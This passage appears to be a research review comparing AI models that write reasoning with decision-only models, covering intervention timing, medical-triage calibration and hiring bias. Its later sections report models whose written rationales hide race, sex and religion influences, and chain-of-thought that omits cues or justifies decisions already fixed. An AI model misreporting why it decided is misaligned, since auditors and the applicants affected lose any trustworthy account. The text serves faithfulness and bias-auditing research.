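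GPT-5.1 scored 0.436 without reasoning and 0.288 with it. With reasoning, its false-intervention rate rose from 47.3% to 73.2%, while its missed-intervention rate fell from 31.2% to 18.8%. The paper's table presents these results as part of the 400-moment test, but the rates match a set of only about 200 moments, 16 of which called for speech. That would mean missed interventions fell from five to three, which could easily be chance. The increase in false interventions is less likely to be chance, since there were nearly 50 more of them.

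Reasoning made untrained Qwen3-8B speak less often and GPT-5.1 speak more often, so a developer can't predict from one model whether reasoning will make another more or less ready to act.

### When the decision becomes readable

If the model had already decided before it started writing, its reasoning would only justify that decision, even though the reasoning came first. Mendi and Bent checked for this using probes, which are simple classifiers that make predictions from a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes at a given token. They used the probes to try to predict the model's eventual decision.

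A probe can succeed even if the model hasn't yet decided whether to speak. If a conversation contains an obvious factual error, almost anything that encodes the words will help predict that the assistant will speak. Mendi and Bent therefore trained another classifier on the words of the conversation alone. Its AUROC was 0.631, and the probe on the activations before reasoning did barely better, at 0.664, so there was little sign of a decision at that point.

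After the reasoning, the probe scored 0.976. Probes placed a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning scored between 0.64 and 0.68, so nearly all of the increase came in the last quarter. In the trained model with reasoning off, a probe at the end of the conversation scored 0.997.

The low figure before reasoning is the most informative of these results because it counts against the idea that the model was only defending a choice it had already made. The two high figures are less informative because they would be high even if the activations only reflected the word about to appear. Just before a model writes a word, its activations have to contain whatever is needed to produce it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports that, in its tests, a probe did no better than chance 16 tokens before the model first wrote the final answer in its conclusion,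 and reached 0.857 one token before. The 0.976 comes from the end of the reasoning, when the model is about to output its decision and has probably just stated it in the text. The 0.997 comes from a model whose next token is the decision.

The low figure is also limited because it comes from 196 three-line contexts that Mendi and Bent rebuilt from the scenarios behind the dataset. On full conversations, they found a modest signal before the model began reasoning, and the words alone didn't explain it.

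Other models sometimes show the opposite pattern. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict from activations whether reasoning models would call a tool, in some cases before the models had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations towards the other choice flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the reasoning that followed often justified the new decision. An auditor therefore can't assume that a chain of thought shaped a decision just because it did so for Qwen3-8B in group chats.

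### Why the test needs filler

Probes show what information is present but not whether the model uses its own reasoning. A more direct test is to cut the reasoning short, force a decision and see whether it differs from the one the model makes with its full reasoning. When Mendi and Bent cut the reasoning off halfway, 27.7% of decisions changed.

The changed decisions in those cases don't by themselves show that the missing text mattered, because without any reasoning this model speaks almost every time. Suppose it has written half a paragraph about whether a group has agreed on the wrong deadline, and cutting the reasoning off there makes it switch from silence to speech. The missing sentences may have contained a good argument for silence, or the interruption may have pushed the model back towards its habit of speaking, whatever those sentences said. Nearly all of the changed decisions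 moved towards speech, which is consistent with the second explanation.

The filler control helps to separate these explanations. Mendi and Bent replaced the reasoning with neutral text of the same length that had nothing to do with the conversation. This changed 40.3% of decisions. Cutting the real reasoning in half preserved the original decision more often than filler did, by 12.6 percentage points, which would not be expected if the content made no difference. Both conditions used the same examples, and a difference that large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.00000007).

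So the content did affect some decisions, but the raw figure of 27.7% doesn't measure how many. Mendi and Bent describe the effect as modest and attribute much of the raw figure to the broken format. That attribution is less certain, because filler removes all of the original reasoning while the cut removes only half, so some of the 40.3% could come from lost content. The 12.6 points also cover only the first half of the reasoning. According to the probes, the decision becomes clear near the end, so the second half may well matter more.

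### Attempts to train the reasoning version

Comparing a trained direct model with an untrained reasoning model is unfair, so Mendi and Bent tried to correct for this by training the reasoning model too.

In masked fine-tuning, the model writes its own reasoning, but training adjusts the weights using only the final decision. Mendi and Bent used only cases in which the model had reasoned its way to the correct decision. They didn't ask another model to explain the correct answers, because they wanted to avoid teaching their own model to write after-the-fact rationales. As a result, the model practised only on cases it could already solve and learned nothing about the opportunities it was missing.

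The model still wrote its reasoning about 99% of the time, but its macro-F1 fell from 0.536 to 0.357 when half of the training examples called for speech. Mendi and Bent attribute this to a change in threshold, since a model trained on more speech will speak more readily in the test. Its AUROC hardly changed, which supports their explanation. But macro-F1 also fell, to 0.455, when the training examples had the same 13% share of speech as the dataset, and a mismatch in that share can't explain this second drop.

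Reinforcement learning lets a model try each case several times and strengthens whatever earned more reward. The version that Mendi and Bent used, called group relative policy optimization, compares each attempt with the others on the same case:

`signal for attempt i = reward of attempt i − average reward of the group`

If the model stays silent in all eight attempts at a moment that calls for speech, every attempt earns zero reward. Each reward then equals the average, so there is no training signal, and the model learns nothing from the cases it gets wrong most consistently. In the original runs, about 15 of every 16 groups of attempts had no variation in reward.

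Training that rewarded correct decisions gave a macro-F1 of 0.520, and adding a bonus when the decision depended on the reasoning gave 0.549. Given how much repeated runs varied, neither result was distinguishable from the untrained model's 0.536. The filler test also shows a flaw in the bonus, which a model could earn if its decision depended on some reasoning being present, regardless of the content.

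Mendi and Bent then used larger groups and more random sampling, which cut the share of groups without variation to about 3 in 16. Performance still levelled off at the same point. The missing signal therefore does not fully explain the plateau, unless the most important errors were concentrated in the few groups that still had no variation.

Another run penalised missed opportunities more heavily than wrong interruptions. The model missed only 6 of the 38 opportunities, but it interrupted wrongly at 79.0% of the silent moments, and its macro-F1 fell to 0.261. The reward made the model more likely to speak but no better at choosing when.

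Despite these failures, reasoning can be compatible with good decisions. In *Speak or Stay Silent*, Bhagtani, Anand and colleagues (2026) tried the approach that Mendi and Bent ruled out. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash each case with its correct answer and had it write a one-sentence reason. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B to write such a reason before its decision. On scripts from the television series *Friends*, where the correct answer is whether a given character speaks next, this model was right 70.8% of the time, compared with 63.6% for one trained on decisions alone. Its macro-F1 was 68.8%, compared with 63.6% for the other model.

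Much of that gain came from speaking less. The published rates imply that the decision-only model spoke at 294 of the 361 moments when it should have spoken, and stayed silent at 280 of the 541 when it should have stayed silent. With a written reason, it spoke at 204 of the first group and stayed silent at 435 of the second. The average of the two success rates rose by only about two percentage points, and someone who minds missed opportunities more than interruptions would prefer the model without reasons.

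The result covers one model on one dataset, and even people found the task hard, averaging about 64% on that balanced measure. Still, it is a counterexample to the claim that training for better decisions must sacrifice written reasons. It doesn't show whether the sentences the model learned to write are faithful, and the way Gemini produced them gives some reason to doubt that they are.

### What the reasoning is worth to an auditor

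Mendi and Bent call a model auditable if it writes reasoning before it acts, and say that the direct model leaves nothing to audit. But nobody in the study used the reasoning to predict, challenge or find errors in the model's decisions. The study can therefore show how many more opportunities the reasoning version misses, but not how much its reasoning helps an auditor.

The closest the paper comes to a test with readers is a check on a different measurement, in which two people read 120 of the model's traces and sorted the reason in each into one of five types, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept, or marked it as having no clear type. They chose the same label only 38.3% of the time. The types overlap, so the readers may have understood a trace the same way but labeled it differently. Even so, an auditor counting how often the assistant spoke up to correct facts would get quite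 different totals depending on who read the traces.

An auditor can also check the direct model without any written reasoning, by counting its errors and running paired tests, as with the refund decisions. However, the person the model interrupts gets no explanation.

Wang and colleagues offer better evidence that reasoning can help an auditor. They showed 15 models a conversation one message at a time and had them decide when to add a given piece of information. The models spoke before any participant would have wanted the information in 46.4% of cases, and after everyone's acceptable period had ended in only 1.0%. These figures can be calculated from the decisions alone. They then had another model classify the reasoning in 4,349 runs. In 92.8% of those runs, the justification for speaking was that the information was relevant at that point. The reasoning explicitly considered waiting in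 only 0.14%.

The decisions showed that the models spoke too early, and the reasoning suggested that they treated relevance as enough reason to speak, without considering whether a better moment might come later. This explanation gives a developer something specific to try, such as a prompt that makes the model compare speaking now with waiting. The reasoning alone can't confirm the explanation, because it may not reflect how the models actually decided. A drop in early interruptions under the new prompt would be better evidence, and the developer could measure it from the decisions alone.

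## Medical triage by a model that returns only probabilities

Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, can't write text, so it has no written reasoning to switch on or off. It is decision-only by design and returns probabilities over options that a developer names. Independent researchers have tested it on medical triage, which involves deciding how urgently a patient needs care and whether there is enough information to decide.

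### What Jev returns

A developer sends Jev a description of a case, called the state, with one or more questions. The *Introduction* to TypeSafe AI's documentation lists three types of question. Choice selects from a list of options, Score places the case on a scale, and Noul gives the probability that a statement is true. Jev evaluates each question separately, so it can't use its answer to one question to answer another.

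TypeSafe AI advises developers to ask Jev only what a knowledgeable person could judge in a few seconds, and to combine the answers in code. This advice fits the model's weaknesses. According to Tech Trenches' *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can’t Write a Sentence*, the company acknowledges that Jev doesn't count reliably, loses accuracy on questions with several linked steps, and drifts when the state contains a lot of irrelevant material. The trouble with linked steps is unsurprising because Jev can't write down intermediate results.

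Almeida (2026), the company's founder, claims in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that Jev is about as intelligent as existing LLMs on quick judgments, roughly a hundred times faster and more efficient, and unable to hallucinate. The last claim is true only in a narrow sense. Jev can't invent a drug or a citation, because it can't write one, but it can give the wrong option a probability of 0.9. Kumari (2026) reports in *What is Jev?* that the company leaves out explanations to save computation. It intends Jev to make many small decisions inside a larger system, and expects ordinary LLMs to handle the tasks that need an explanation.

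TypeSafe also says it trained Jev to give calibrated probabilities, using a method it calls reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. That claim is easier to test than a claim about intelligence.

### Scoring a set of probabilities

The Brier score measures how far a set of probabilities was from the correct answer. For one case with several options *k*, it is

`B = Σ_k (p_k − y_k)²`

where *y* is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Suppose a model gives 0.1 to asking for more information, 0.2 to self-care, 0.5 to a routine appointment and 0.2 to urgent care:

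```
routine appointment correct:  0.1² + 0.2² + (0.5 − 1)² + 0.2² = 0.34
urgent care correct:          0.1² + 0.2² + 0.5² + (0.2 − 1)² = 0.94
```

Lower scores are better. A model that always gives each of the four options a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75, and one that gives a wrong option a probability of 1 scores 2.

The score rewards a model for reporting the true chances. If the correct answer is option *k* in a share *q_k* of many similar cases, the average score is

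`Σ_k (p_k − q_k)² + Σ_k q_k (1 − q_k)`

The second sum depends only on how uncertain the cases are, so the model can reduce only the first. The first sum is zero when the model's probabilities equal the true shares.

Expected calibration error (ECE) looks only at the probability of the top option, which it treats as the model's confidence. It sorts the cases into bins by confidence, then compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right:

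`ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|`

Here *n_m* is the number of cases in bin *m* and *N* is the total. If a model's confidence averages 0.8 across a bin of 100 cases and it gets 60 right, that bin has a gap of 0.2.

A model can have an excellent ECE and still be useless. In the triage test described below, a baseline gave every patient the same probabilities, based on each of the four options' share of an earlier set of cases. Its top option had a probability of 36.5% and was correct 35.6% of the time, so its ECE was 0.009. No real model had an ECE close to that. The baseline's Brier score was 0.730, only slightly better than giving all four options equal probabilities, because the Brier score also penalises failing to tell patients apart.

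### Better probabilities than decisions

*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev with four general-purpose models on CARE-Bench, a benchmark that reveals each patient's history in stages. At each stage, the model either asks for a necessary clarification or recommends self-care, nonurgent care or urgent care. The main test had 135 decision points from 62 cases. Jev gave its probabilities directly, while the other models wrote theirs as four numbers on request, with no explanation.

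| Model | Macro-F1 (higher is better) | Brier (lower is better) | ECE (lower is better) | Needed clarifications found, of 37 | Cost per 1,000 calls | Seconds for 925 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.461 | 0.610 | 0.226 | 3 | $0.019 | 107 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.510 | 0.630 | 0.133 | 3 | $0.095 | 252 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.416 | 0.793 | 0.317 | 0 | $0.125 | 180 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.512 | 0.667 | 0.203 | 4 | $0.077 | 381 |
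| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.564 | 0.632 | 0.241 | 10 | $0.719 | 484 |

Jev came fourth on macro-F1, averaged over the four actions, but had the best (lowest) Brier score. This is possible because F1 counts only the top option. A model that gives 0.45 to a wrong action, 0.40 to the right one, and 0.10 and 0.05 to the others has a Brier score of 0.575, while a model that is nearly certain of the same wrong action scores close to 2.

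Jev's lead over DeepSeek on the Brier score is only 0.020, and the study has no direct test of whether chance could explain it. But Jev also had the lowest Brier score on the benchmark's two other sets of cases, which contain 609 and 181 decision points, so the lead is probably real. Jev's fourth place on decisions is less stable, since it came second and third on those sets.

Jev's probabilities look worse on negative log likelihood, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. This measure is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability given to the correct option, so the penalty is 4.6 when *p* is 0.01 but only 0.7 when *p* is 0.5. Jev scored 1.371, slightly worse than the 1.347 of the baseline that ignored the patients. It must sometimes have given the correct action almost no chance, which matters if that action was urgent care.

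A second test used 453 conversations about possible emergencies from another benchmark, HealthBench. Physicians had judged whether each patient needed emergency care now, didn't need it, or might need it depending on a fact missing from the conversation. Jev again had the lowest Brier score, 0.299 against 0.306 for Sol, and its macro-F1 of 0.788 was second to Sol's 0.812. It labelled none of the 134 non-emergencies as definite emergencies, but it labelled 61 of them as possible emergencies. It missed 6 of the 139 real emergencies, compared with 2 for Sol.

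In the triage test, Jev was 1.7 to 4.5 times faster and 4 to 37 times cheaper than the other models. These advantages are much smaller than the company's estimate, which Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* gives as up to 193 times faster and 445 times cheaper than frontier models such as GPT-6 Astra. The other models tested were smaller or older than Astra, and they wrote only a few numbers, whereas a frontier model often reasons at length before it answers.

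### Asking whether there is enough information

Jev wrongly recommended care at 34 of the 37 points where a clarification was needed. It did much better when urgent care was correct, choosing it at 22 of 26 points.

Models that write full replies also tend to recommend care too soon. In the original CARE-Bench experiments, reported by You and colleagues, only 33.5% of free-text replies asked for a clarification when one was needed. Those experiments used a different procedure, so this figure isn't directly comparable with Jev's 8%.

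You et al. then asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about whether there was enough information to choose a care action. With a threshold of 0.5, Jev flagged 36 of the 37 points that needed clarification. It also flagged 54 of the 98 points that didn't, so only 40% of its flags were necessary.

The first version of this experiment used the Noul question type, which might have explained the improvement. A follow-up used identical wording for a Noul question and a two-option Choice question. With both types, the model found 36 of the 37 points, and it raised 53 false alarms with Noul and 54 with Choice, so the improvement came from asking about sufficiency separately.

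Jev's original answers also contained more information about missing facts than its top choices showed. If Jev gives 0.3 to asking for information and 0.4 to a routine appointment, the appointment is its top choice, but 0.3 may still be high enough to justify a question. You and colleagues used the earlier cases to choose a lower threshold that kept false alarms to 10%. On the test cases, the original four-option probabilities then found 17 of the 37 points, with 16 false alarms. The separate question, with its own threshold, found 26, with 15 false alarms. The false-alarm rates were about 16% and 15%, above the intended 10%, so a clinic would have to check any threshold on its own patients.

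The best setting depends on how bad it is to miss a needed question. If a miss counts twice as much as a needless question, the weighted error total is 69 for the original top choice, 56 for the separate question at 0.5, and 37 for the separate question with the adjusted threshold. If a miss counts ten times as much, the totals are 341, 64 and 125. The separate question at 0.5 then has the lowest total, even though it leads to a needless question for more than half of the patients who don't need one.

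### Triage failures that come from the answer format

Jev's missed clarifications depended partly on how the researchers posed the question, and other triage failures depend on the format in which the model has to answer. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on the same 60 cases in two formats. In one, the model had to choose a letter from A to D, each standing for a level of care. In the other, it replied freely, and two LLM judges assigned the reply to one of the same four levels.

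On cases in everyday language, removing the prose hurt one Gemma model and helped another. Gemma 3 4B was right 71.7% of the time with free text and 55.0% with letters, while the larger Gemma 3 12B rose from 71.7% with free text to 81.7% with letters. Qwen3-8B also did better with letters, by 6.7 points, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The smaller Gemma had a problem with the particular way the original test matched letters to answers. In 14 cases, it got the answer right only in free text, and in all 14 the letter it chose meant seeing a doctor in a few weeks when the patient should have seen one within 24 to 48 hours. A clinic that saw only this test would have concluded that the model underestimates urgency. But when Fraile Navarro and colleagues tried all 23 other ways of matching the letters to the options, its average accuracy with letters rose to 69.8%.

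The researchers also used probes to test whether the models' activations showed that a case was an emergency. While the models were reading the patient's story, the probes identified emergencies almost perfectly in both formats, with AUROCs of at least 0.95. Just before the models gave their letter, the AUROC was 0.87 for the smaller Gemma, 0.84 for the larger one and 0.53, close to chance, for Qwen. This drop doesn't explain the differences in accuracy, because the signal stayed strongest in the smaller Gemma, the only model that letters hurt, and nearly vanished in Qwen, which did slightly better with letters.

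The effect also appears in larger models. Fraile Navarro and colleagues cite their own earlier study of an asthma emergency, in which GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models chose the right level of care in 0% to 24% of runs when they had to answer with a letter, and in 100% when they could answer in free text. Two Claude models did no worse when restricted to letters.

Free text also allows answers that a list of four options can't express. The larger Gemma sometimes gave conditional advice, such as going to the emergency room if blood pressure is above one level and to a clinic if it is lower. A clinician judged three of these replies appropriate. A developer who uses Jev would have to add an option for conditional advice and write the conditions in advance.

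### What an auditor can do with the numbers

An auditor who has the probabilities and the correct answers can draw a reliability plot, which shows how often the model is right at each level of confidence. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, did this for the software company Verne. Jev sorted each message into one of 77 categories. It was right 97.5% of the time when it gave a probability of 1.0, but only 44% of the time when it gave one between 0.6 and 0.7.

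A model can be well calibrated on one task and badly on another. Jev's expected calibration error was 0.226 on CARE-Bench and 0.081 on HealthBench. Molas (2026) explains in *Jev can't be calibrated* why no vendor can promise calibration in general. Suppose two companies receive the same ambiguous email, and emails like it are spam 70% of the time at one company and 30% at the other. Jev gives both the same probability, so it must be wrong for at least one of them. Molas recommends treating the outputs as scores and recalibrating them on local data.

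A common way to do this is to fit a single number *T*, called a temperature, on a few labelled cases:

`new p_k = p_k^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)`

With *T* = 2, the earlier probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 become about 0.16, 0.23, 0.37 and 0.23. Islam fitted a temperature on 50 labelled messages and cut Jev's error by a third. The options stay in the same order, so the top choice doesn't change, but a rule for acting only above a certain confidence will work better.

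A confusion matrix counts how often a model gives each answer for each correct answer. It shows the direction of mistakes, such as the 61 non-emergencies that Jev labelled as possible emergencies. An auditor can also repeat or reword the questions. When You and colleagues sent identical requests about the 135 test points a second time, one Noul decision and two Choice decisions changed. Rewording the sufficiency question changed 15 Noul decisions and 17 Choice decisions. With the new wording, Noul raised 40 false alarms instead of 53 but missed two more needed clarifications, so the wording is another setting that someone has to choose and record.

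None of these methods shows which missing fact mattered. If Jev gives a probability of 0.7 to asking for more information about a patient with chest pain, a nurse can't tell whether the missing fact is the patient's age, when the pain started or what medicine the patient takes. Jev also can't write the question to ask the patient. A developer could ask a separate Noul question about each fact, but that covers only the facts the developer thought of. An auditor could also add a fact to the state and see whether the probabilities change, but would have to guess which fact to add. A written rationale could include the missing fact, though it might give the wrong one.

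### How reasoning can spoil the probabilities

The triage study compares different ways of getting probabilities without a rationale, because You et al. disabled or minimised reasoning in every model. Reported reasoning-token usage was zero for the GPT and Gemini models and unavailable for DeepSeek. The study therefore doesn't measure what Jev loses by giving no reasons.

Research on other tasks suggests that reasoning might improve a model's decisions but make its probabilities less useful. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen3 models on common-sense questions and content moderation. They used the probability of the decision token as the model's confidence and compared two training methods. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to output the correct decision immediately. Reinforcement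 learning with verifiable rewards let the model reason first, then gave it a reward of 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one.

On the common-sense questions used for training, the largest model reached 81.3% accuracy with supervised fine-tuning and 83.8% with reinforcement learning. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 16.8 percentage points before training. Supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 6.0, but reinforcement learning reduced it only to 14.8, leaving most of the model's overconfidence in place.

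To find the cause, Yaldiz and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to the opposite answer. The decision switched in 92% to 100% of cases, and the new decision still had a probability close to 1. The last token was copying the conclusion of the text before it, so its probability measured how clearly the reasoning pointed to an answer and gave little information about whether the answer was right.

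This also explains why rewarding correct answers didn't help. In at least 94% of the attempts sampled before training, the decision had a probability above 0.99, so there were hardly any cautious attempts for reinforcement learning to strengthen.

The supervised models differed from the others in both their training and their lack of reasoning. Either difference could explain the result, so it doesn't establish that decision-only models are better calibrated. The experiments also covered only models of up to 8 billion parameters.

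### Training a model to be unsure

Yaldiz and colleagues propose training the decision token separately from the reasoning, which gets the usual reinforcement learning. If the decision is correct, training pushes its probability towards 1, and if it is wrong, training pushes the model towards equal probabilities for all options. Training does not make the chosen option less likely than the others, because the model would then argue for one answer and output another.

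For the smallest model, this reduced the ECE on the common-sense questions from 24.4 to 16.0 points with no loss of accuracy. The 4-billion-parameter model's ECE fell from 17.0 to 12.9, but it lost 2.7 points of accuracy. On a second set of common-sense questions that the models hadn't trained on, all three were more accurate and better calibrated than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) instead train the model to state its confidence along with its answer. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds a Brier score to the reward, as MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* explains. In its simplest form, with *q* for the stated confidence and *correct* equal to 1 or 0, the reward is

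`reward = correct − (q − correct)²`

A wrong answer stated with 95% confidence receives a reward of −0.90, while a wrong answer at 50% receives −0.25. If an answer has a true chance *c* of being right, the model maximizes its average reward by stating *q = c*, which gives an average of *c²*. Since *c²* rises with *c*, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, rather than picking an obviously wrong answer and stating low confidence.

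RLCR reduced calibration error by up to 90% in a model with 7 billion parameters, without reducing accuracy. MIT EECS also reports that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse than it was before training, whereas Yaldiz and colleagues found a small improvement, due mostly to higher accuracy. In both studies, ordinary rewards left the models overconfident.

The MIT team also found that a separate classifier trained on the model's outputs performed better when those outputs included written reasoning about uncertainty, particularly when the classifier was small. A model like Jev produces no such text, so any information about its uncertainty has to be in the probabilities.

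### When to hand a case to someone else

Better probabilities are useful mainly because they tell a system when not to act. A system can defer uncertain cases to a person or a larger model. If a wrong decision costs *w* and a review costs *h*, and the reviewer is always right, the system should act only when

`p ≥ 1 − h / w`

Suppose a bank loses £5 when it sends a message to the wrong team and pays £2 to have a person sort a message instead. If Jev's probabilities are accurate, the bank should accept any decision with a probability of at least 0.6. But Islam found that Jev was wrong 56% of the time in the range from 0.6 to 0.7, so accepting those decisions would cost £2.80 each on average, more than the £2 for a person. Recalibrating on 50 labels cut Jev's error by only a third, so the bank might do better to choose the threshold directly from past results, as the triage researchers did.

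Learned deferral fits the handover rule to cases where both the model's and the reviewer's answers are known. The system can then hand over the cases where the reviewer does better, which aren't always those where the model is least sure. If a patient hasn't said when the chest pain started, a nurse reading the same message may do no better than Jev, so the system should ask the patient instead.

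Even a simple threshold can work well on a narrow task. Tech Trenches describes one engineer's test of Jev on 1,105 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of hidden instructions meant to hijack AI agents. The system accepted Jev's answer only when Jev gave yes or no a probability of at least 0.90. Jev met that threshold in 41.1% of the cases, about 454, and got all of them right. The true error rate on similar cases is therefore probably below 0.7%, but the other 651 cases would still need to be decided another way.

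## Hiring decisions and the influences a rationale leaves out

A triage rationale can help by naming a fact that the model lacks. In hiring, auditors worry more about facts that shouldn't have counted, such as an applicant's race or sex. When researchers compared the reasons models wrote about applicants with what changed the decisions, they found that the reasons often left out those influences. Written reasons are therefore an unreliable way to catch discrimination, which makes removing them less of a loss to auditors.

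### Bias in realistic hiring prompts

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real CVs from the information technology sector and asked whether to interview each applicant. Each CV appeared under different names, chosen to suggest that the applicant was Black or White and male or female, so a consistent difference in interview rates had to come from the name. The models answered yes or no, either immediately or after writing brief reasoning. Each prompt also contained one of four warnings against discrimination, ranging from a short reminder about the law to a detailed set of fairness principles.

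These warnings worked in a simple version of the prompt, where the interview rates of Black and White applicants differed by about 2 percentage points or less in the four open models. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no.

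Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description caused this, but the gaps stayed about the same when they removed it.

Other models can favour White and male candidates instead. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to the current generation, on 24,024 paired job postings each. Models that favoured Black-coded names tended to favour female-coded names too, but one model favoured both White-coded and male-coded names. Gao and colleagues also mention a June 2026 ruling by a federal judge in California that the software company Workday must face class-action claims over its screening algorithms. The claims allege discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers, which is the opposite of what Karvonen and Marks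 found for race and sex. An employer therefore has to test its own system rather than rely on results from others.

### Writing reasons has no consistent effect on fairness

Writing a rationale could make a decision fairer even if the rationale never mentions race, and Karvonen and Marks found some support for this. When the prompt included details about Meta, the racial gap in the three commercial models disappeared if they reasoned before answering. The gap returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. That test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone. A company that tried only the first prompt would have wrongly concluded that reasoning protects its applicants from this bias.

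In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models with and without a written rationale. They wrote one CV without a name for each of 100 jobs in Singapore, then made 40 variants of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with a particular ethnicity and sex. The models either chose between a variant and the original CV or scored each CV out of 100. In half of the conditions, the models had to explain their decision in two or three sentences before giving it.

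Tan and colleagues measured bias as the gap between the best-treated and worst-treated of eight groups. In the direct comparisons, the average gap in win rates was 6.5 points without a rationale and 7.2 with one. When the models scored CVs, the gap in how often a group had a top-scoring CV was 6.3 points without a rationale and 7.2 with one. Some models were fairer with a rationale and others were less fair, and none of the tests for a consistent direction was significant. On this evidence, removing the rationale would neither fix the bias nor make it noticeably worse.

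These models generally favoured Chinese and Caucasian men and ranked Malay and Indian women near the bottom. Although names had been removed, a model could infer applicants' ethnicity almost perfectly from the languages on their CVs. A preference for some hobbies might be reasonable, since a robotics club, for example, could suggest technical interest relevant to the job. But when Tan and colleagues varied only the languages, for jobs that required no particular one, the Chinese-associated CV still won most often in all four models they tested.

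### What models write about the applicants they favour

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, to see whether reading them would have exposed the bias. They checked only conditions with statistically significant bias, and found no explanation that mentioned race or gender.

The researchers then tested Claude 4 Sonnet with its built-in reasoning turned on, in a setting where it selected Black and female applicants for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 CVs, changing the demographic signal changed the decision. That signal was the only difference between the two versions of each CV, but it was not acknowledged in the reasoning for any of them.

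Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this search so that auditors wouldn't have to guess every bias in advance. One LLM reads a few applications and proposes features that might matter, such as the applicant's sex or fluency in Spanish. An LLM writes two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without. The model under test reasons about each version and makes a decision. When the two decisions differ, another LLM checks whether the reasoning cites the feature as a justification. Arcuschin and colleagues report an "unverbalized bias" if the feature has a statistically significant effect and the reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

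They applied the method to seven models in hiring, loan approval and university admissions. In hiring, most of the effects that the models didn't mention in their rationales were between 3 and 5 percentage points. Five models favoured women and five favoured applicants with Black-sounding names. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, also favoured Spanish speakers, although the job description didn't mention languages.

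One pair of loan applications shows why such a bias is hard to spot by reading rationales. The applications differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, treating the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem. It approved the other, writing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Either explanation would look reasonable to a reviewer who saw only one of the files.

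Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, mentioned demographics much more often. One race-related feature appeared in 67.5% of its responses to the original applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But mentioning a feature doesn't show whether it affected the decision. In loan cases, Grok's responses sometimes mentioned an applicant's heritage and called it irrelevant, and Arcuschin and colleagues counted that as citing the feature. Such a response shows an auditor that the model detected the applicant's heritage, which is a good reason to run a paired test, but the claim that heritage was irrelevant could still be false.

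The individual results are uncertain. Only 67% of the detected effects had 95% confidence intervals that excluded zero, and rewriting an application to change one feature can accidentally change another. The hiring test also used only one job, in software engineering. The overall pattern is firmer, because across the three tasks and six of the models, all 22 gender effects favoured women and all 21 race or ethnicity effects favoured minorities. The method also worked reasonably well on planted biases, finding 34 of the 40 cases in which Arcuschin and colleagues told a model to apply a bias secretly.

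### Testing whether a rationale is faithful

Comparing paired applications reveals an influence that the rationale leaves out. Other tests examine how the written reasoning relates to the decision, and each supports a different conclusion.

| Test | What researchers do | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted cue | Add a hint that changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it | Whether the model reports a known influence |
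| Truncated or corrupted reasoning | Cut the reasoning short, add a mistake or replace the text with filler | Whether the answer depends on the text |
| Probe before reasoning | Predict the final answer from activations before the model starts writing | Whether information about the answer is already present |
| Activation patching | Overwrite the activations at the reasoning tokens | Whether the answer depends on what the model computes at those tokens |

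In 2023, Turpin and colleagues popularised testing models by inserting a cue into the prompt. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was (A), which made models more likely to choose (A) on the next question. Their explanations gave reasons for that answer but left out the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues ran similar tests on models trained to reason at length. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a cue, the cue appeared in its written reasoning 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1.

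Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests treat an incomplete explanation as an unfaithful one. A cue can change what the model writes, and the text can then change the answer, even if the cue never appears in it. To measure this, they separate two effects of adding a cue. Write *p* for the probability of the answer that the cue suggests:

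```
direct effect   = p(cue, old reasoning)    − p(no cue, old reasoning)
indirect effect = p(no cue, new reasoning) − p(no cue, old reasoning)
```

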